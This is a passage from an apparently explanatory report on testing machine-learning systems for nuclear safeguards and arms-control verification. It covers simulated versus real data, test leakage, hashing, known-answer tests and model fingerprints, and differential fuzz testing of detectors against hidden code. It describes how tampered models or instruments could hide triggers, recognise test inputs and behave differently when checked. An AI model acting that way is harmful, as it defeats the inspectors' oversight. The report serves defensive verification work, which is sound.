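penalty = average similarity among simulated spectra + average similarity among real spectra − 2 × average similarity between simulated and real spectra

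The penalty is zero when the collections match. Training reduces this penalty and the network's errors on labeled simulated spectra at the same time. The real spectra need no labels because the penalty compares whole collections.

But without labels, an inspectorate can't tell whether the adaptation has worked. Lalor and colleagues tried seven adaptation methods on this transformer, and accuracy on the lanthanum bromide spectra ranged from 0.746 to 0.904. The worst method did slightly worse than no adaptation. The researchers could identify the best method because they had kept the labels of the test spectra. An inspectorate would likewise need some real spectra from known sources, at least for testing. It would need far fewer than for training, since 299 independent correct identifications would support an error rate below 1%.

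Lalor and colleagues attribute the perfect score in the last row to an easy dataset, in which each spectrum contained one isotope and the signal was strong. The way they divided the data may also have helped. They assigned 15,091 real lanthanum bromide spectra at random to training, validation and testing. With 32 isotope classes and four shielding arrangements (none, steel, lead and polyethylene), there were at most 128 combinations, or more than 100 spectra for each on average. Most test spectra must therefore have closely resembled some in the training data. The score shows that the network can identify these isotopes in these arrangements. A plant with mixed materials and weak signals would be a harder test, and the researchers recommend trying one.

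The averages hide some bad failures. The transformer correctly identified only 17% of the potassium-40 spectra before adaptation and 83% afterwards. Potassium-40 is a common natural isotope, so mistaking it for something else would mainly cause false alarms. More worryingly, the unadapted network classified a plutonium-239 spectrum as antimony-124, probably because of a peak from slight contamination or background radiation. The network's confidence gave little protection against such errors before adaptation, when it differed from actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Adaptation reduced the gap to about 4 points.

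Even a change of simulator can make a model less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers trained the transformer on spectra from one simulator, GADRAS, and tested it on spectra from another, Geant4. It had to estimate the proportions of up to 14 isotopes in a mixture, with a score of 1 for a perfect estimate. The transformer scored 0.653, compared with 0.895 when it trained on Geant4 spectra, and the best adaptation method raised the score only to 0.691. If a supplier reports excellent results on simulated spectra, an inspectorate should ask whether the test and training spectra came from the same simulator.

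Conditions can also change after a model has passed its tests. An operator may install brighter lamps or buy a new type of cask, and a detector's response can drift. Anderson and colleagues suggest monitoring the distribution of a model's outputs, since a shift may reveal that the data have changed. If a camera model usually gives empty-bay images a score of about 0.05 and the typical score rises to 0.30, something has changed, even if no image has crossed the threshold. Inspectors would then need to test the model on new known events to find out whether it still detects casks.

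### Substitutes for real diversions

So far, the known events in these tests have been routine ones, because confirmed diversions are so scarce. For cask detection, routine transfers are still a fair test of how well the model would detect a diversion, unless the state uses an unfamiliar container or covers the cask with a tarpaulin. A cask looks the same whether or not its destination is declared, and the model only has to detect it. The inspector then compares the transfer with the declaration.

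Testers can stage such events. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* describes a detector for casks and fuel assemblies that its developers evaluated on data from test facilities at Brookhaven and Sandia. At such a facility, testers know exactly what moved and when, and they can repeat a movement with the lights off or the cask half hidden. But the background and camera positions differ from those in a working plant, so the results are subject to domain shift. Staging the event in the plant would be more realistic, but it would take up the operator's time and reveal what the inspectorate was testing.

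A training exercise can provide similar images, but what it shows depends on what people measure. Puyleart and colleagues processed images from their exercise overnight and presented the results to the participants on the last day. The participants liked being able to search by typing a description, which is useful evidence about whether inspectors would want the tool. To show whether inspectors should rely on it, someone would also need to count the objects it missed.

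Another approach is to train a model without any examples of diversion. *Safeguards applications* (Evans, 2024) describes a Sandia program that learns only what normal surveillance video looks like and flags segments that differ from it. Sandia has passed the algorithm on to the IAEA. Training only on normal video solves the shortage of training examples, but testers still need abnormal events to find out how many the program misses. Such a program may also miss a diversion that closely resembles normal work.

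Researchers simulate events that are too expensive or dangerous to stage, such as the diversion of spent fuel. A state could remove some of the fuel pins, the thin rods that make up a fuel assembly, and replace them with dummies. Rossa and Borella (2019), in *Use of machine learning models for the detection of fuel pin replacement*, note that a common type of assembly has 264 pins, which gives a "practically infinite" number of diversion scenarios. There are about 3 million ways to choose just three pins, and about 3 × 10^79 ways to choose any number of them. They simulated some of these scenarios.

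With so many possible scenarios, how testers choose them matters more than how many they run. A thousand random scenarios can support a low miss rate for random replacements, but a state hiding a replacement would look for the pattern that disturbs the measurements least. Testers could look for it too, for example by having a separate team search the simulator for the replacements the model is worst at detecting. This wouldn't give the miss rate used in the formula, but it would show how poorly the model performs in the worst known case.

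*Improvements on the detection of partial defects in spent fuel* (2022) later used simple machine-learning methods to estimate how many pins had been replaced. The models gave the exact number in more than 80% of cases, though locating the replaced pins remained difficult. The remaining errors are not equally serious for safeguards. Inspectors will still investigate if a model estimates 19 replaced pins when there are 20, but they probably won't if it estimates none when there are two. An inspectorate would therefore want to know how often the models classified an altered assembly as intact, broken down by the number of pins replaced.

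Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Simply Forensic's *Detecting nuclear threats with artificial reasoning*, researchers from Pacific Northwest and Sandia built a virtual replica of such a plant and trained a model to detect patterns of diversion in its process data. The simulation results encouraged them, but one researcher thought it "unlikely that this approach would be used in the near future". In the replica, the researchers decide how material can go missing and how noisy the instruments are. A real plant will have leaks, blockages and badly calibrated sensors that the replica doesn't include, and a model may mistake these for diversion or fail to detect a diversion among them.

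Some real measurements are therefore necessary even when they are few. O'Neal, Martinson and Chirayath (2024), in *Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Nuclear Forensics Methodology*, insist that developers who start from simulated data should validate their method on physical samples whenever they can. They did so with a new sample of chemically separated plutonium. One sample can reveal a serious error in the simulation, but it gives almost no information about the error rate, because by the formula one correct result supports only the claim that the rate is below 95%.

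Large collections of real data have a different weakness, which is that their labels may be wrong. Nuclear explosion monitoring, a neighbouring field, has hundreds of thousands of gamma spectra that experts have already analysed, and Metz (2025) describes their use for training models. If the experts' analyses serve as ground truth, a test measures agreement with the experts, and a model that repeats their habitual mistakes will get a perfect score. Metz writes that the methods for validating such models still need careful development. Testers can avoid the problem by using a smaller set of spectra from sources whose composition is known independently, for example from chemical analysis.

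### When test data leak into development

A test result also loses its value if the developers have already used the test data, even indirectly. Anderson and colleagues call this "leakage" and warn that it makes models look better than they are. They think it is a particular risk in nonproliferation work because developers have so few relevant examples that they keep reusing the same ones.

The most obvious problem is overlap between the training and test images. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports the early cask trial, in which a model trained on about 1,900 images was tested on 475 others chosen at random. Surveillance cameras often take many pictures of the same movement. If a random split puts one picture of a transfer in the training set and the next in the test set, the model can do well by recognising that scene. Smaller training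 sets also worked nearly as well in the trial. That may mean that casks are easy to recognise, but it would also happen if many of the images were nearly identical. Testers can find out which explanation is right by keeping all the images of one event in the same set, and by holding back whole months or whole facilities for testing.

Repeated use of the same test can also cause leakage, even without any overlap. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them all on the same 59 transfers. Each version has a 4.85% chance of passing without a miss. If the versions miss transfers independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0485)^20, or 63%. The developer can then keep a version that passed and truthfully report 59 tests without a miss. That result would normally support a miss rate below 5%, but here the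 developer has selected a version that passed by chance from 20 equally poor ones. Versions of one model usually share some misses, which lowers the 63% but doesn't remove the bias.

An inspectorate can prevent this by giving the test footage to people outside the development team and having them test the finished model once. It could also test the model on footage recorded after the developers have frozen it, which they cannot have seen. This works well with the Euratom tool, since every new review period supplies fresh images from the same camera. If the model fails, however, the developers will want to see the events it missed so that they can correct it, and those events then become development data. At a pond with 20 transfers a year, collecting another 59 will take three years.

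## Testing whether the system has been altered

Testing a system on three years of collected cask transfers may not show how it will behave if someone alters it afterward. The inspectorate therefore has to keep showing that the system in use is the one it approved, because a state that wants to interfere can wait until after approval.

### The Idaho proposal and its premises

In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*, Schanfein and Rynes (2022), both at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, considered data that reach the IAEA over remote links. They worried that an attacker could manipulate the data on the way, leaving the IAEA unable to draw conclusions it could defend. They proposed testing "an algorithm's decision-making process". They expected the test to show that the algorithm works properly and supplies trustworthy data, and to let users confirm over time that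 the data are authentic.

Their abstract calls the test "a simple programming method" but does not give its steps. The laboratory returned to the subject two years later, when Shaw Wen presented *AI/ML Lock and Key* (2024) at a conference in Idaho Falls. The American Nuclear Society's programme for the session, *Lightning Talks* (2024), lists it as a seven-minute talk. The talk's full title refers to verifying unaltered algorithms, which is a narrower aim than verifying the data.

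Whatever the procedure, a test of decisions supports trust in a system only as part of a longer argument:

1. The system gives the expected answers to a set of test inputs.
2. The program that answered the tests is the program that processes the real data.
3. The real data are genuine.
4. Therefore the inspectorate can trust the system's output.

The test establishes only the first premise, because someone who controls the computer could use the approved model to answer tests and run a different one on the real data. *CheckNet* (2019), which proposed a way to verify a model's results when it runs on somebody else's device, also describes a "lazy" third party that may return random or old results to avoid doing the calculation. Inspectors can make substitution harder by mixing test images into the ordinary stream so that software on the machine cannot distinguish them. Cryptographers have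 also developed proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, but these require a lot of extra computing.

Testing decisions supports the third premise even less. If a state replaces the live camera feed with last week's footage of an empty loading bay, an unaltered model will correctly score that footage at 0.05, even though it doesn't show what is in the bay now. Protection against this has to start at the camera, with a sealed housing and a device that signs each image with a secret key. An inspector could also hold a printed test pattern in front of the lens. That would test the camera and the data link along with the model, but only while the inspector was there.

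The argument has two further gaps. The approved version may itself have been corrupt, and a system can pass every test but treat other inputs differently from the approved version. The likelihood of the second problem depends on the kind of comparison the inspectorate makes.

### File hashes

The strictest test compares the files themselves. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, and changing a single weight in a model with many millions of them gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The inspectorate hashes all the system's files when it approves them, stores the hashes somewhere safe, and repeats the calculation later. If the hashes match, the files are the same, including any parts of the model that no test image would exercise.

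Comparing the model's hash with the one recorded at approval detects a hidden trigger that an attacker has added since, even if the trigger responds to only one image in a billion. No test of the system's decisions can detect such a trigger as reliably. The comparison also takes seconds and needs no cask transfers.

But the inspector has to trust the computer that calculates the hash. An attacker who controls that computer can make the hashing program display the stored value. The inspector can avoid this by removing the disk and reading it on a computer that has never left the inspectorate's custody. This is easy for the IAEA's camera-review model, which runs on the agency's own servers, but for an instrument in a cabinet at a plant, the inspector has to open the instrument.

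A hash is computed from a stored file, so even a correctly reported hash can miss changes to the program running in memory. Vavrek and colleagues staged this kind of tampering in their experiments, using hidden code to replace some standard functions while the analysis program was running. The program's file never changed, so its hash would still have matched. They compare this with Stuxnet, malware that attacked centrifuges by substituting a library in their control software.

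A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the binary file that the machine runs. If the compiler is corrupted, it can add hidden functions to a program whose source code is clean. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want the inspector to have the source code, the binaries and the compiler, though they say that checking these is necessary but not sufficient.

Hashes work for data as well. C2PA is an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests storing a training set's hash in a Content Credential, so that later users can check whether the data has changed. An inspectorate could do this with its labelled footage. The hash would show whether the labels had changed since it was recorded, but it would not reveal earlier mistakes, such as an inspector labelling a covered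 cask as irrelevant.

### Known-answer tests

An inspector who cannot access the files, or does not trust what the machine reports about them, can instead use a known-answer test. This compares the system's outputs with a baseline, the outputs recorded from a trusted copy.

Known-answer tests need no ground truth, because the expected output is whatever the trusted copy produced, right or wrong. An inspectorate can make thousands of these tests in an afternoon from its archive of ordinary footage, even if it would have to wait three years for 59 confirmed cask transfers.

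Tests are more likely to detect an alteration if the inspectorate records scores as well as labels. Suppose an altered model still gives the right label for 99% of images. By the formula for known events, an inspector who compares only labels needs 299 images for a 95% chance of seeing a difference, while one who compares scores may need only one. For example, if the baseline score for a cask image is 0.94 and the system now gives 0.91, the inspector can see that the system has changed, even though the score is still above the threshold of 0.80 and the label is the same.

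The test images have to stay secret. An attacker who knew them could store the right answers and have the system return those whenever a test image arrived. Equipment outside the inspectorate's control may keep a copy of any image it processes, so an inspector should not count on using the same image there twice. If the inspectorate records baselines for 1,000 images and uses 20 new ones in each monthly check, they will last a little over four years.

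Test images should also look ordinary. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A tampered camera-review system could similarly detect tests and change its behaviour if the test images were patterns of random dots, or if they always arrived at nine o'clock on the first of the month. Images from the archive are harder to identify as tests if they show the same camera position and have plausible dates.

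### Inputs that react to small changes

Most archive images make poor tests of the weights, because the model is already certain about them. The last step in a typical classifier turns a total t, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The score hardly changes with t near either end of the scale. Suppose somebody alters the weights slightly, and t rises by 0.04 for every image. An image that scored 0.99 now scores 0.9904, while an image that scored 0.50 now scores 0.51, a change about 25 times as large. An inspector who wants to notice small alterations should therefore choose images that score near the middle of the scale.

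It is possible to do much better by designing the inputs. For a small alteration,

change in score ≈ sum over all weights of (sensitivity of the score to that weight × change in that weight)

How sensitive a model's scores are to changes in its weights depends on the input. Training uses these sensitivities to decide how to adjust each weight. A designer of test inputs instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps to make the sensitivities as large as possible. He, Zhang and Lee proposed such inputs in 2019 for models that customers run on a cloud company's computers. The inputs and their recorded scores together serve as a fingerprint of the model.

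A fingerprint can reveal alterations that an accuracy test would almost certainly miss. If an attacker retrains the model to ignore any cask with a certain mark, the retraining normally shifts many weights. The fingerprint may then change even though none of its images contains the mark, so the inspector does not have to guess what the mark looks like.

A fingerprint of 20 inputs would miss many small alterations, because a model with a million weights can change in a million independent directions and each recorded score rules out roughly one of them. An attacker needs to know the 20 inputs to find such an alteration deliberately, which is another reason to keep them secret. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and add a separate rule to the surrounding software. The fingerprint would not detect that, but a hash of the software would.

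Designing these inputs requires access to the weights, which a commercial supplier may refuse. The inspectorate could ask the supplier to design them, but then the supplier would know what they are. It could instead search its own archive for images with scores near 0.50. *A Power Play in AI Security* describes Michscan, a more recent method for models that the user cannot open. Michscan, developed by two researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, looks for signs of alteration in the electrical power a chip uses while it runs the model. The article's claim that users without full access to a model can otherwise do very little to detect a swap is about right for a sealed instrument that displays only "cask" or "no cask", but too pessimistic for a system that reports exact scores. Measuring the power requires a physical connection to the device, so Michscan would suit an instrument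 in an inspector's hands better than a distant server.

### Differences between machines and after retraining

An unaltered model can also give slightly different scores on two computers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep many more digits, but a neural network performs millions of additions, and graphics processors and software libraries differ in how they order them.

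Inspectors therefore need a tolerance for small differences, because otherwise they would get a false alarm whenever the inspectorate replaced a processor. They can set it by running the approved model on every type of machine they use and recording how far the scores vary. If scores from machines running the approved model differ by up to 0.0005, a tolerance of 0.001 leaves some margin. In the example above, the image that moved from 0.99 to 0.9904 would stay within the tolerance, while the one that moved from 0.50 to 0.51 would have changed by ten times the tolerance. Sensitive inputs are therefore most useful when scores vary widely between machines and the tolerance has to be larger.

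Comparing labels would have the same problem, because an image that scores 0.80003 on one machine and 0.79998 on another falls on different sides of the threshold, although nothing important has changed. A tolerance also lets an attacker's alteration pass if it keeps all the test scores within that tolerance. Where possible, the inspectorate should run its comparison on the same type of processor and with the same libraries as it used for the baseline.

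Alterations are harder to detect after retraining, because retraining is supposed to change the model. Euratom inspectors train their camera-review classifiers themselves, and may need to retrain one with new labels after the operator installs brighter lamps. This changes the hash and most of the scores, so the inspectorate can no longer use the old baseline. If an attacker slipped an alteration into an approved update, later comparisons would show no discrepancy.

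The simplest safeguard is to treat the retrained model as a new one, with new tests on known events, a new hash and a new baseline. The inspectorate cannot do this often at a pond with 20 transfers a year. It can also check the retraining itself. If it keeps the data, settings and sequence of random numbers used in training, somebody else can repeat the training and should get nearly the same model.

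Repeating all of a large model's training takes a lot of computation. *Verifying Integrity of Neural Networks via Blockchain*, by Standing, Dagher and colleagues, proposes that whoever submits a model should also submit a complete record of its training, and that independent verifiers should recompute selected parts. A shared ledger keeps the results so that nobody can quietly revise them. Recomputing only some parts means that the verifiers can miss tampering. If they recompute 10 of 100 intervals at random, they have a 10% chance of picking the one interval an attacker interfered with, or a 67% chance of picking at least one if the attacker interfered with ten. The paper tries to improve on random choice by selecting significant intervals and by searching the record for anomalies between successive versions of the model.

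Euratom's classifiers are small enough that an inspectorate could probably repeat the whole training each time. This would show that the training program did what the record describes, but it would also reproduce any wrong labels in the data, so a second inspector would still have to review a sample of the labels.

### Random settings and a noisy detector

The comparisons so far have concerned software. An attacker could also interfere with a radiation instrument's crystal, power supply, electronics or firmware (the built-in software that runs the electronics). Vavrek and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and two American universities, developed a test that covers all of these at once. They designed it for arms control, where a country has a strong motive to pass off a fake warhead as real.

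They started from fuzz testing, which programmers have used since the late 1980s to find bugs. A fuzz tester feeds a program random inputs and watches whether it crashes. Nobody needs to work out the right output for each input, so the tester can try a huge number of them. In differential fuzz testing, two programs that should behave alike receive the same random inputs, and any difference in their outputs points to a fault in one of them. Vavrek and colleagues compare a single instrument with itself at two different times:

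1. The inspector chooses a long series of random settings for the instrument, measures a radioactive source at each setting, and keeps the spectra as the baseline. The series stays secret.
2. The inspector hands the instrument to the host for certification, and the host may tamper with it.
3. The inspector and the host use it together for the treaty measurement.
4. The host returns it at once, so that there is no time to undo any tampering.
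5. The inspector repeats the series with the same settings and source, and compares the new spectra with the baseline.

If the treaty allows it, the inspector can also repeat the series before the treaty measurement. This guards against malicious code that deletes itself when its work is done.

The settings include some that nobody would choose for a real measurement. An attacker's code has to behave correctly under inspection conditions, and the attacker will probably not have prepared it for a detector whose gain (signal amplification) has been halved.

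Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched instrument never produces exactly the same spectrum twice. If a channel of the spectrum collects N counts on average, the number in any one measurement typically differs from N by about the square root of N. With an average of 100 counts, results of 92 and 107 are both unremarkable. Vavrek and colleagues therefore compare two spectra with a version of the chi-squared statistic, which measures differences against the size that chance would produce:

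statistic = average over all channels of (first count − second count)² / (first count + second count)

When the spectra differ only by chance, the squared difference in the numerator is, on average, about equal to the denominator. Each channel then contributes about 1, so the average across channels is also about 1. A statistic far above 1 means the spectra differ by more than chance explains.

A given proportional change in counts is much easier to distinguish from noise when the channel has more counts. Suppose hidden code adds 10% to the counts. Ignoring noise, a channel with 100 counts in the baseline now has 110 and contributes 10²/210, or about 0.5, to the statistic. A channel with 10,000 counts now has 11,000 and contributes 1,000²/21,000, or about 48.

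Noise contributes 1 to the statistic, and a 10% increase adds about N/210, where N is the average number of counts per channel. The statistic therefore exceeds 2 when N is more than 210, which is roughly 215,000 counts over the 1,024 channels of the instrument in the experiment. Detecting a 1% increase would take nearly a hundred times as many counts. An inspector can detect smaller alterations by measuring for longer or using a stronger source, and needs to decide beforehand how small an alteration would matter.

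### What the experiments found

Vavrek and colleagues built a demonstration instrument from a four-inch cube of sodium iodide, a crystal that gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it. A light sensor and a small computer turned the flashes into a spectrum. They placed a weak caesium-137 source next to the crystal and made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, with random values for the gain and the pulse width, which governs how the electronics process each flash. They then staged two kinds of tampering.

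In the first, hidden code added false counts during the hour of the planned inspection to make up for material that the host had removed from the weapon. The inspector randomly varied the computer's clock between 1 pm and 4 pm, among other settings. When the researchers repeated the series on the untouched instrument, every value of the statistic stayed below their alarm threshold of 2. On the altered instrument, 38 of the 100 values exceeded it. About a third of the clock settings fell within the inspection hour, so 38 is roughly the number to expect if the test detected the code nearly every time it was active.

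The second kind of tampering depended on the counts. When a total looked wrong, the hidden code adjusted it towards the expected one, as it would have to do to disguise a hoax warhead. But the random settings also changed the totals legitimately. The code adjusted those totals too, which exposed the tampering in 70 of the 100 measurements.

| Hidden code reacted to | Alarm threshold | Untouched instrument | Altered instrument |
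|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 2 | none of 100 above | 38 of 100 above |
| Total number of counts | 4 | nearly all below; one clear false alarm | 70 of 100 above |

The researchers doubled the threshold in the second experiment because the untouched instrument gave less consistent results. Temperature affects the light sensor's gain, which stretches or squeezes the whole spectrum, so two measurements can differ even when nobody has altered the instrument. The first comparison on the untouched instrument was anomalously large and exceeded even the higher threshold, possibly because the detector had only just started up. Under the stated rule, any comparison above the threshold raised an alarm, so an inspector who applied it strictly would have falsely accused the host.

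A rule that allowed an occasional alarm would have avoided this, since one alarm in 100 comparisons is easy to tell from 70. Inspectors will need such a rule anyway, because if each comparison has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a series of 100 has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that future versions must correct for this, and that they set their thresholds in a "somewhat ad-hoc fashion". An inspectorate would have to set both the threshold and the rule before seeing the results.

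Conditions in the laboratory were also more stable than they would be in the field. The researchers recorded both series in the same room within a few hours. In a real inspection, weeks might pass between the two, and the instrument would travel between countries with different temperatures and background radiation. The inspector would need either a steadier detector or a higher threshold, at which more tampering would go undetected. The researchers suggest a detector made of cadmium zinc telluride, which is less affected by changes in its surroundings. They are also exploring ways to stabilise the gain, but these make the instrument more complex and give an attacker more places to interfere.

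### Tampering that the random settings never trigger

Both kinds of hidden code reacted to something the inspector was varying. The test is much less effective if the code is triggered by a condition that the series rarely or never includes. In the first experiment, the code was active for one hour of the three-hour range of clock settings. If it had been active for only one minute, a series of 100 random settings would have had about a 43% chance of hitting that minute. The inspector can improve the odds by choosing more settings close to the planned time of the inspection, which both sides know.

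A more serious weakness is that every measurement used caesium. Vavrek and colleagues point out that hidden code could analyse the spectrum and act only when it recognised weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. No number of measurements with a caesium source would activate it. The inspector could use standard sources of uranium and plutonium, but these are harder to transport and handle.

Taking more measurements does not generally solve the problem, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A million 30-second measurements would take almost a year. The researchers suggest some ways to learn more from each measurement. The inspector could record how long the computer takes and how much of its capacity it uses, since code that rewrites data convincingly may need extra computation. The inspectorate could also build several identical instruments, run a different series of measurements on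 each, choose one at random for the inspection, and take some of the others apart afterwards.

Some equipment is badly suited to the method. Instruments for measuring warheads often have an information barrier, which hides the secret spectrum and shows only a few bits of output, such as a green or red light. An alteration that changed the spectrum noticeably might still leave the light green. For security, designers also tend to give these instruments very few adjustable settings, so the inspector has little to vary. Vavrek and colleagues present the method as one tool among many for making cheating difficult and expensive.

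Their test is still far more demanding than the checks under New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Its inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear. They authenticated a counter with a functional test, holding a calibration source near it and checking that the count rose. They did little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. The treaty's one permitted extension ended in February 2026, so these checks are now a precedent for future agreements.

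A functional test finds a broken detector or a disconnected cable. It would not have found either kind of tampering in the experiments, because both altered instruments still responded to a source. This limitation was more tolerable for New START because a basic counter has few places to hide malicious code. A gamma spectrometer with an operating system and a machine-learning model has many more.

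Safeguards inspectors rely on seals, tags and cameras to show that nobody has opened the locked cabinets where they leave instruments between visits. Vavrek and colleagues think their method could supplement these measures, for example by deterring someone who believed they could defeat a seal. They have not tried it on safeguards equipment, and their demonstration instrument contained no machine-learning model.

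If the instrument used a neural network to identify isotopes, the inspector could record and compare the network's scores at each random setting, along with the spectra. The scores would vary between measurements because the spectra do, so the inspector would first have to repeat the series several times on the untouched instrument to learn how much variation is normal. For a surveillance camera, the random settings might be exposure, frame rate and clock time. The inspector would use a printed chart under a fixed lamp instead of a radioactive source, because the view of a working fuel pond keeps changing.

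## Checking the intermediate steps of a decision

Comparing a system with its baseline can show that something has changed, but not which part is at fault. An inspectorate can learn more if the system produces intermediate results, such as the outline of a cask or the share of an isotope in a sample. Testers can check an intermediate result by itself if it represents something for which ground truth exists. For example, a person can draw the correct outline of a cask on the same image, but nobody knows the correct value of the 300th number in the middle layer of an ordinary neural network. Researchers can use probes to search such numbers for meaningful information, but a developer can also design the system so that its intermediate results have a meaning from the start.

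### A camera system in four stages

Suppose a developer extends a camera-review system to also work out, in four stages, what moved and whether the operator had declared it.

| Stage | Intermediate output | Possible ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object | An outline around each large object | Outlines drawn by a person |
| Identify the container | "Transfer cask", "empty cask" or "tool crate" | The number on the container, read by an inspector |
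| Track its movement | A path with start and end times | A staged movement, or a second camera |
| Compare with the declared schedule | "Declared" or "undeclared" | Answers worked out by hand |

Testers run the system on 100 known transfers, and it gives the right final answer for 88. The developer can't tell from that figure alone what to repair, so the testers go through the 12 failures and note the earliest stage that went wrong in each. They find one missed object, one misidentified container and ten lost tracks, all in transfers where a crane had passed in front of the cask. To check whether the tracker is at fault, they give it hand-drawn outlines for those ten transfers. If it still loses the cask, the developer has to improve the tracker, but if it now succeeds, the outlines it had been receiving were too poor.

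Good stages can still make a mediocre system. If each of the four stages is right 98% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain is right in

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.92

or about 92% of cases. The true figure could be as high as 98% if all four stages fail on the same dark nights, and it can't be much lower than 92% even if no two failures ever coincide. This holds only if the testers measured each stage on the inputs it receives in use. A tracker that scores 98% with hand-drawn outlines may do worse with the rougher ones from the first stage.

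Testing each stage separately also helps when there are few known events. Showing at 95% confidence that a stage fails less than 2% of the time takes 149 tests without a failure. At a pond with 20 transfers a year, collecting that many complete transfers would take more than seven years. But testers can check the identification stage on any container that comes into view, whether or not it leaves the building. The comparison stage needs no footage, so they can invent thousands of movements and schedules for it, including undeclared movements that no archive contains. They would still need some complete transfers to find faults in how the stages work together.

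End-to-end tests, which check only the final answer, can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the tracking stage records every movement an hour late because the camera's clock is wrong, and a bug in the comparison stage also shifts the operator's schedule an hour later. Every transfer matches its declaration, and the system passes. When a technician corrects the clock, every declared transfer looks undeclared. Testing each stage separately would have found both errors.

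A system can also reach the right answer without detecting the object that matters. The nearest published example is from shipping. *Computer Vision-Based Early Detection of Container Loss at Sea* (2026) describes a system that outlines the containers on a ship's deck, tracks them and measures how far each one moves. It raised the alarm for every test video in which containers were visibly unstable, but it failed to outline a container lying horizontally. This presumably did not affect the result because others nearby were moving too. At a fuel pond, only one container may move, and a system that fails to outline it could miss the movement.

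### Reconstructing a spectrum

Radiation data allow a check that camera images do not, because physicists can calculate what a given mixture of isotopes should look like to a detector. Van Omen and Morrow (2024), in *A Semi-Supervised Learning Method to Produce Explainable Radioisotope Proportion Estimates*, used this at Sandia. Their neural network estimates how much of a gamma spectrum comes from each of six isotopes: americium-241, barium-133, cobalt-60, uranium-232, californium-252 and europium-152. The program then works backwards from the estimate to a spectrum:

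reconstructed spectrum = sum over the six isotopes of (estimated proportion × reference spectrum of that isotope)

A simplified case with two isotopes and three energy channels shows why this is useful. Isotope A puts 70%, 20% and 10% of its counts in the three channels, and isotope B puts 10%, 30% and 60%. An equal mixture should give 40%, 25% and 35%. If the instrument measures close to those shares, the estimate "half A, half B" fits the data. But if it measures 60% in the middle channel, no mixture of A and B fits, since neither puts more than 30% there. Either something else is present or the instrument is faulty.

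The comparison needs no ground truth, only the measured spectrum, so the program can repeat it for every real sample. Van Omen and Morrow also made it part of the training. Their training program minimised a weighted sum:

total error = 0.15 × error in the proportions + 0.85 × mismatch between the reconstructed and original spectra

They chose the weights after training 105 versions of the network. Putting 85% of the weight on reconstruction gave close reconstructions without making the proportions much less accurate.

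The final network learned from 900,000 simulated spectra. Its estimated proportions, on a scale from 0 to 1, were wrong by an average of 0.035 on simulated test spectra and 0.07 on test spectra derived from real measurements. If the average covers all six isotopes, as is usual, an error of 0.07 per isotope adds up to 0.42 per spectrum. Half of that total is overestimates and half is underestimates, so the network would have assigned about 21% of a typical signal to the wrong isotope.

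The test on real data also drew on only four recordings, one from each source, although it included 100,000 spectra. A computer made these spectra by mixing the recordings in random proportions and adding noise. Van Omen and Morrow had also adjusted the recordings' energy scale by hand to match the simulations. The result shows that the network can separate mixtures of those four recordings, but it is weaker evidence about how the network would perform on a new sample of the same isotopes in a different building.

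An estimate can be wrong even when it reconstructs the measurement well. When the researchers measured single sources, the network identified the main isotope correctly every time, but it attributed much of the barium-133 signal to californium-252, which was not present. The two isotopes have similar spectra on this type of detector, so a wrong mixture can reconstruct the measurement almost as well as the right one. An inspector would need a different kind of measurement to tell them apart. A neutron counter would work because californium-252 emits neutrons and barium-133 does not.

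### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Van Omen and Morrow added a second, much simpler model to check whether a spectrum resembles anything the network can handle. It raises an alarm when the mismatch between the reconstructed and measured spectra exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies with signal strength, because a weak signal is noisy and gives a poor reconstruction even when every isotope in it is familiar. To set the threshold, the researchers sorted simulated spectra into 15 groups by signal strength, found the mismatch that only 1% of each group exceeded, and drew a smooth curve through the 15 values.

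The network was tested on mixtures that included bismuth-207 or caesium-137, neither of which was in its training data. Signal strength was defined as the source's counts divided by the square root of the background counts. At a strength of 50, or about 6,700 source counts against 18,000 from the background, the network detected nearly all the mixtures in which the new isotopes supplied more than half the signal. It did worse with potassium-40, radium-226, thorium-232 and cosmic radiation, whose spectra resemble those of the six isotopes used in training. It detected all of these only when the strength was above 80 and they made up more than 70% of the signal.

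These results are encouraging for cases where an inspector opens a container and finds something entirely unexpected. They are much less reassuring for cases where a state hides a little plutonium behind a strong, familiar source, because the unfamiliar part might then supply only a tenth of the counts.

The false-alarm rate also needs a separate test. The researchers set the 1% threshold on the same simulated spectra they had used to choose the network's settings, so 1% is a target for simulations, not a rate measured on real samples. Sandia National Laboratories' *Module riid.models.neural_nets.lpe*, the public code for this kind of model, sets the threshold on the training spectra and defaults to a 5% rate. An inspectorate that kept this default should expect about 50 false alarms per 1,000 spectra like those used in training, instead of the 10 expected at 1%, and possibly more on real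 spectra.

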